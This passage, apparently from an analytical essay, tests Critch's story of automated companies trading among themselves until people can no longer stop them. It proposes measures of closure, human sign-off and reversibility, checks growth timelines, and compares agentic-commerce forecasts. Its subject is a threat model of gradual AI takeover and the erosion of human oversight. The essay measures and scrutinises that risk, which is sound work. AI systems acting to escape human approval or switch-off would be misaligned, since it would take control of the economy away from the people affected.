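On the other reading, these are the limits Critch expected competition to wear away, and people will check orders only while checking is worth the time. Suppose a shopper values her time at $20 an hour. Checking an order for 30 seconds then costs her about 17 cents. If a wrong order costs her $10 in postage and trouble, checking is worthwhile as long as it catches an error in more than one order in 60. Agents failed far more often than that in Visa's test, so for now she should check. A much better agent would remove her reason to check, even if the law didn't change. For a $5,000 transfer that she couldn't get back, checking would stay worthwhile until the agent made fewer than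 one error in 30,000. People will therefore probably stop approving small purchases long before they stop approving large transfers.

So far, though, shoppers let agents buy for them because it is convenient, not because competition forces them to. A shopper who keeps checking her orders doesn't go out of business, so the pressure Critch describes acts on the companies that serve her. Customers who want an agent to pay their bills can already choose Wells Fargo over JPMorgan, and those who want Muse to do their shopping can go to Walmart instead of Amazon. If enough customers did so, the stricter companies would have to allow the same or lose business. But few people use agents so far, and an analyst at the research firm Forrester said most people don't even know what they are, according to Realtid.

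Most of the changes at banks in late 2026 tightened control over agents. JPMorgan, Citigroup and Schwab kept outside agents from moving money, and PNC will soon require its own consent. Among sellers, Amazon and United tightened control, while Walmart and Shopify loosened it by opening their shops to Muse. American Express also loosened control over payments, and the Ninth Circuit took away one of Amazon's legal options. The new liability terms at Wells Fargo and Target give customers a reason to watch their agents more closely, but they also remove much of each company's own reason to insist on supervision.

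Nearly all of these changes affect where an agent may act, and few affect whether a person approves the purchase. If Amazon reversed its block on Muse, which asks for approval before it buys, agents could reach far more goods and people would still approve the purchases. Walmart gave up approval in some negotiations with its suppliers, where consumer protections and shoppers' distrust matter little.

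## What scale and growth would count for or against the story

Agents' total sales can rise or fall a lot without changing who makes decisions or who depends on whom, so each of the five claims drawn from Critch's story needs its own measure. Closure is the hardest of the five to measure.

### Closure in a group of three companies

Suppose three highly automated companies trade with one another: a steelworks, a robot maker, and a data centre that runs software for the other two. The table shows what they buy in a year, in billions of dollars. Each column is a buyer and each row is a seller, as in economists' input-output tables.

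| Seller | Steelworks buys | Robot maker buys | Data centre buys | Group buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steelworks | – | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Robot maker | 2 | – | 1 | 3 |
| Data centre | 1 | 2 | – | 3 |
| Subtotal from inside the group | 3 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Outside power companies | 1 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| Outside suppliers of ore, parts and chips | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 7 |
| Employees | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 9 | 8 | 8 | 25 |

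The three companies buy $25 billion a year, $10 billion of it from one another, so closure (the share they buy within the group) is 40%. That internal trade would be nearly 700 times the yearly rate of agent payments on blockchains. But the group would stop operating within hours if the outside power companies stopped supplying it, although electricity is only 16% of what it buys. Doubling every number in the table would raise internal trade to $20 billion a year but leave closure at 40%.

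The group also needs outside customers, because it pays $15 billion a year to outside suppliers and employees and has to earn that money from sales unless it borrows. A group with 100% closure would have no such bills and wouldn't need outside customers.

Closure depends on which companies we include in the group. Suppose we add the power company that sells the group its $4 billion of electricity. The power company spends $5 billion a year, $1 billion of it on the group's robots. Purchases now total $30 billion, of which $15 billion are internal, so closure rises to 50% even though no company has changed suppliers. Anyone who tracks closure over time should therefore decide in advance how to choose the companies, for example by how automated they are, and not add a company because it trades with the others.

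An input-output model is closed when every input comes from a sector inside it. *The networked input-output economic problem* (2024) shows that the input shares in each column of a closed model add up to one. In the example, the shares from inside the group add up to only 0.33, 0.63 and 0.25, so the group is not closed. Wassily Leontief, who invented input-output analysis, started with a closed model of the whole economy. *Interrelations among scientific fields and their relative influence revealed by input-output analysis* (2015) notes that consumers can count as another sector, which supplies labour and takes products in return. A production web would be closed without that sector.

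Payroll understates how much a group depends on people, because its suppliers have workers too. Employees in the example receive $4 billion directly. If 60% of the $11 billion that goes to outside companies also ends up as pay (60% is roughly labour's share of US GDP), workers receive a total of $10.6 billion, or 71% of the $15 billion that leaves the group. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed a measure that follows labour back through the supply chain, called the "network-adjusted capital share". *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a measure of whether a process could sustain itself with no human labour anywhere in its supply chain. Trammell's measure seems to be the closest published measure to closure.

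Official statistics may not be good enough for either measure. In August 2026, Epoch AI estimated that US GDP figures miss most of the income that the chip designer Nvidia generates in the country, which lowers measured growth by about 0.3 percentage points. It attributed the gap to Nvidia's supply chain, in which other companies make the chips. If GDP figures can miss most of the income from a company that large, they could easily miss trade between a few hundred automated companies.

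### Five measures and their thresholds

No published source seems to set thresholds for the five claims, so the ones below are proposals in round numbers. Other people could reasonably choose different ones.

| Claim | Measure | Result that would support the story | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| People sign off on few deals | Share of spending with no human approval at large companies that used to require it | Over 50%, with managers saying they gave it up to keep pace with rivals | Under 10% five years after software can do the job reliably |
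| The two sides have different owners | Share of agents' trade in which agents of separate, verified owners decide for both sides | Over half, on a total above $10 billion a year | Under 5% once someone has checked the owners |
| Closure is high | Share of purchases from inside a fixed group of automated companies, with pay, power and materials included | Above 50%, after rising for at least three years | Flat or falling while the same companies become more automated |
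| Trade reaches physical sectors | Share of agent-to-agent trade in materials, construction, utilities and machinery | Over 25% | Under 5%, even as agents' total trade grows a hundredfold |
| People lose the power to stop it | Time and cost of switching off the purchasing software and returning to human buyers | An owner or government tries and has to give up | Regular trials succeed within days at a cost the companies can bear |

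No single result in the table would be enough. Different owners already trade on stock exchanges with almost no human sign-off, but the exchanges depend on outsiders for nearly everything they use up. An energy supplier too important to switch off would meet the last test without any agents. The results would be worrying together, especially if closure rose in physical sectors while companies lost the ability to bring back human buyers.

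The direction of change in closure matters more than its level. A group whose closure rose from 10% to 30% in three years would be better evidence for Critch's story than one that had stayed at 55% for decades, since some ordinary industrial groups may well buy half their supplies from one another.

Agents' trade would look more like a niche if it grew mainly in data, software and consumer goods, at prices people set. At $10 billion a year, that niche would support many companies but would still be small compared with the trade that older ordering systems handle.

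### Published proposals for measuring human influence

Kulveit and colleagues suggest detecting gradual disempowerment by tracking measures such as the share of GDP that goes to labour, the share attributable to AI, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the scale of unsupervised AI spending. This last measure is close to the sum of delegated purchases and agent-to-agent transactions. It would include payments by invoice and card as well as on blockchains, but companies would have to report it because outsiders can't see it.

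Chan and colleagues recommend that measurements of AI companies automating their research cover, among other things, how much of the research budget goes to capital instead of labour, how researchers spend their time, where AI takes part in high-stakes decisions, and which permissions AI systems have. They distinguish the capacity to oversee a process from the oversight people carry out, because a company may have enough staff to check the work but choose not to. Both the capacity and the oversight can also fall in purchasing. A company that has stopped asking its buyers to approve orders can quickly start again if it still employs them, but not if it has dismissed them.

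Chan and colleagues suggest that companies report sensitive measures confidentially to governments, which might publish only industry totals. The same arrangement would suit purchasing, since manufacturers are unlikely to reveal which suppliers they let software deal with but might tell a statistical office what share of their spending no person approved.

Other proposals measure how much machines do. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) uses public statistics on AI investment, adoption by companies, robots, the energy that computing uses and changes in employment to test whether economic action is shifting towards machines. It does not claim that the shift is complete. Progress on these indicators would show that some conditions for Critch's story were in place, but not that machines were making the purchasing decisions, since a factory full of robots can still have a manager who signs every order.

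The crypto research firm Messari uses "Agentic GDP" to mean economic value that non-human actors generate autonomously, according to Yellow's *Solana Quietly Built A Payment Stack Designed Just For Machines*. The figure could be high even if people directed all the activity and received all the benefit. It would also be hard to interpret if it counted money that only passed through agents, as Virtuals Protocol's figure of the same name did.

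### How long growth would take

Agents made $3.7 million of blockchain payments in the third quarter of 2026, according to Allium's data in COINTURK, which is $14.8 million at a yearly rate. If payments kept doubling at a steady pace, the wait for a larger total would be:

years needed = doubling time in years × log2(target / present volume)

Going from $14.8 million to $1 trillion takes about 16 doublings, because $1 trillion is about 67,600 times as much and log2(67,600) is about 16. One trillion dollars is roughly a quarter of the value of goods US manufacturers shipped for electronic orders in 2019.

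| Target per year | Doublings | Doubling every 4 months | Every 7 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 6.1 | 2.0 years | 3.5 years | 6.1 years |
| $100 billion | 12.7 | 4.2 years | 7.4 years | 12.7 years |
| $1 trillion | 16.0 | 5.3 years | 9.4 years | 16.0 years |

A doubling time of seven months is close to the pace Shopify has observed. Observer's *Shopify CEO Tobi Lütke's $3.7 Billion Quarter Tests His A.I. Shopping Strategy* (2026) reports that Shopify's orders from AI channels rose 3.3-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, which implies a doubling every 7.0 months (12 / log2(3.3)). But this figure measures the number of orders rather than their dollar value, and people paid for many of them in the ordinary way. Shopify's president also cautioned that agents' shopping volume was still small.

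The starting figure matters less than one might expect. If only a tenth of the $14.8 million is trade between different owners, reaching $1 trillion takes 3.3 more doublings, which adds 1.1 years at the fastest pace in the table and 3.3 years at the slowest. Even growth from about $100,000 a year, near the low end of Hodge's estimates of what agents spent through x402, would take 23 doublings to reach $1 trillion, or just under 8 years if each takes four months.

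The pace matters much more, and nobody knows what it will be. According to Inc. Russia's figures for Stripe's Link wallet, the doubling time of agents' spending had lengthened from about 8 days to a month by mid-November. If the mid-November rate was $700 million a year, around the middle of the range that the holiday total implies, it would take another 10.5 doublings to reach $1 trillion. That would happen by early February 2027 at the earlier pace and by early autumn at the later one, and neither date is believable.

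Even a gradual slowdown in growth makes the timeline much longer. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, 16 doublings take 4 × (1.1^16 − 1) / 0.1, or 144 months. That is 12 years, compared with 5.3 years if every doubling took four months.

Volume can also fall, and then the formula gives no date. Agent payments on Solana dropped 99%, from $5.8 million in December to $54,000 in July, according to *Polygon Just Overtook Base in the Race for Real AI-Agent Payments*, a trade article that deserves some caution. The article also puts genuine payments over Solana's whole history at only $1.1 million. If the December figure includes fake payments, at least four-fifths of it was fake. Much of the fall therefore probably came from fake activity ending, and a growth rate measured up to December would have been meaningless.

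### What the forecasts count

The best-known forecast, from the consultancy McKinsey, is *The agentic commerce opportunity* (Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel, 2025). It projected that by 2030 agents could "orchestrate" $900 billion to $1 trillion of consumer retail revenue in the United States and $3 trillion to $5 trillion worldwide. Schumacher, Roberts and Giebel described these figures as early estimates based on census data and forecast adoption rates. In their outline of a typical purchase, the agent presents a few options and the customer approves one, so sales that a person approves still count. The totals exclude services and trade between businesses.

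McKinsey has since co-authored another report with the same $1 trillion figure, this time with the shopping-centre trade body ICSC, according to Customer Experience Dive. The newer report repeats the figure and doesn't independently support it.

Bain's *2030 Forecast* (2025) is lower, at $300 billion to $500 billion, or 15% to 25% of US online retail. It includes purchases that agents start or influence as well as those they complete.

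The market research company EMARKETER forecasts in its base case that AI-driven purchases will grow from 3.2% of US online retail in 2026 to 15.8% in 2030 (Canaves, *US Ecommerce 2026*). EMARKETER (2026) counts an order as AI-driven if the shopper placed it in ChatGPT or a similar service, followed a link from one, or used a retailer's own assistant during the visit, so an order can count even if no agent paid for it. Most of these sales will come through retailers' own tools, such as Walmart's Sparky, according to the title of another EMARKETER chart, *Retailers' AI Tools Will Account for the Majority of AI-Driven Ecommerce Sales* (2026).

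The other forecast is a scenario in which agents carry out whole purchases, from noticing that the coffee has run out to paying for more. Digiday presented it as a forecast of agents' own purchases: $1.44 billion in 2026, $1.59 billion in 2027, $1.76 billion in 2028 and $2.17 trillion in 2030. Purchases would grow more than a thousandfold between 2028 and 2030. The 2030 figure would be over a third of the $6.2 trillion that Forrester expects for all US retail sales that year, in shops and online, excluding cars and petrol.

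According to EMARKETER's note to the scenario, the forecast covers all products and services that Americans order online, apart from a few categories such as travel, and describes what happens to that total if shoppers come to trust agents. A chart from February was titled *End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Push US Ecommerce Sales to Almost $2 Trillion* (2026). Digiday therefore very probably wrote "billion" where it meant "trillion". With that correction, the series grows by a steady 10% or 11% a year.

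The $1.44 billion is therefore not an estimate of what agents buy. That rules out both the 0.09% share of US online retail calculated from it and the 10.6% growth rate that looked far too low for agents' sales. The scenario instead estimates how much agents might add to total spending. Lamb's *How End-to-End Agentic Commerce Could Affect Ecommerce Sales* puts US online sales nearly 12% above the baseline by 2030 if everyone adopts agents, or about $230 billion of a $2.17 trillion total.

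| Forecast for 2030 | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| McKinsey, United States | $900 billion to $1 trillion | Consumer goods whose sale agents "orchestrate" |
| McKinsey, world | $3 trillion to $5 trillion | The same |
| Bain, United States | $300 billion to $500 billion | Online purchases that agents start, influence or complete |
| EMARKETER base case, United States | 15.8% of online retail, or about $300 billion | Orders placed in, linked from or assisted by an AI tool |
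| EMARKETER agent scenario, United States | $2.17 trillion | All online retail, if shoppers fully adopt agents |

EMARKETER's estimate for 2026 is just under $50 billion, so its base case implies that sales will double about every 19 months. To reach McKinsey's $1 trillion from the same starting point, they would have to double every 11 months. Even if McKinsey is right, the $1 trillion would be consumer sales, which don't raise closure. None of these forecasts includes a figure for agent-to-agent transactions between companies.

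### What low volume in 2026 can show

In the slower versions of Critch's story, trade comes after automation, so both people who believe the story and people who don't would expect little agent-to-agent trade in 2026.

Companies that hope for a boom in agent payments interpret low volume similarly. Amplify Partners' *The most boring question in finance is also the most important one*, a post by an investor in Allium, concedes that agents "don't pay at scale yet" but argues that "traffic precedes transactions". It cites Cloudflare's report that bots overtook people on the web in June 2026. Mastercard's chief executive, Michael Miebach, told investors that agents' volumes were not yet significant but rising every week, according to The Paypers' *Mastercard and OpenAI sign agentic commerce partnership* (2026). Both may be right, but low volume can't prove them wrong unless they say when the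 transactions should arrive.

A likelihood ratio shows more exactly why low volume at this stage should hardly change anyone's mind about Critch's story. The ratio is the probability of some evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of the same evidence if the claim is false. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of low volume now is 95% if the story is broadly right and 99% if it is wrong. The ratio is then 0.95 / 0.99, or about 0.96. Someone who gave the story a 10% chance beforehand had odds of 1 to 9, and multiplying those odds by 0.96 lowers the probability to about 9.6%.

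High volume would have been more informative, if it was real. On the same assumptions, its likelihood ratio is 0.05 / 0.01, or 5, which would raise the story's probability from 10% to 36%. But we usually see only a reported total, which people can inflate cheaply. If fake payments add 9 percentage points to the chance of a high reported total whether or not the story is right, the ratio falls to 0.14 / 0.10, or 1.4, and the probability rises from 10% to only about 13%. A high reported total is therefore weak evidence until someone checks who owns the wallets.

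The fast version, in which CoinMart's bargaining software leads to deals with almost every major company within 150 days, is easier to test. By the end of 2026, x402 had been available for about a year and a half, and nothing similar had happened. This is fairly strong evidence that no such process began with the first agent payment protocols, but it doesn't rule out one beginning later with software that bargains much better.

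Low trading volume between agents would also be stronger evidence against the story once companies had automated. Suppose that by 2035 software did most of the management at thousands of manufacturers, but people still approved nearly every large contract and the manufacturers bought most of their supplies from human-run companies. The chance of seeing this might be 20% if the story is right and 90% if it is wrong. That likelihood ratio of 0.22 would lower a 10% belief in the story to 2.4%.

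### Tests that don't have to wait for volume

A critic could fairly object that a story deserves little credit if no early data can count against it. Critch's main version begins "someday" and gives few dates after that, so its supporters can say every year that the automation hasn't gone far enough. Supporters also can't count low trade volume as a successful prediction, since everyone else expected it too.

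The best reply is that the structure of trade and the power to reverse it can be tested much sooner than its scale. A statistical office could take the 100 most automated companies in an industry and record each year how much they buy from one another and from human-run suppliers. Critch's argument implies that the share they buy from one another should rise as they automate, and the rise should be visible while their combined trade is still a tiny part of the economy. If they automated rapidly for five years and that share didn't change, that would be some evidence against the argument, at least for that industry.

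Reversibility is easier to test. A company could switch off its purchasing agents for a day, have people place the orders, and record the delays and extra cost. One success would be weak evidence about the distant future, because the boards in Critch's story could also have intervened in the early years. Repeated trials would be more useful, since the delays and extra cost should increase if the company is becoming more dependent on its agents.

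Suppose a company's software places 1,000 orders a day, and the company still has 15 buyers who could each review 48 orders a day. Together they could check 720 orders, or 72%. Three years later the software places 2,000 orders a day and six buyers remain, who could check 288, or 14%. To approve every order again, the company would need 42 buyers. It could hire the other 36 as long as enough people still knew how to do the job.
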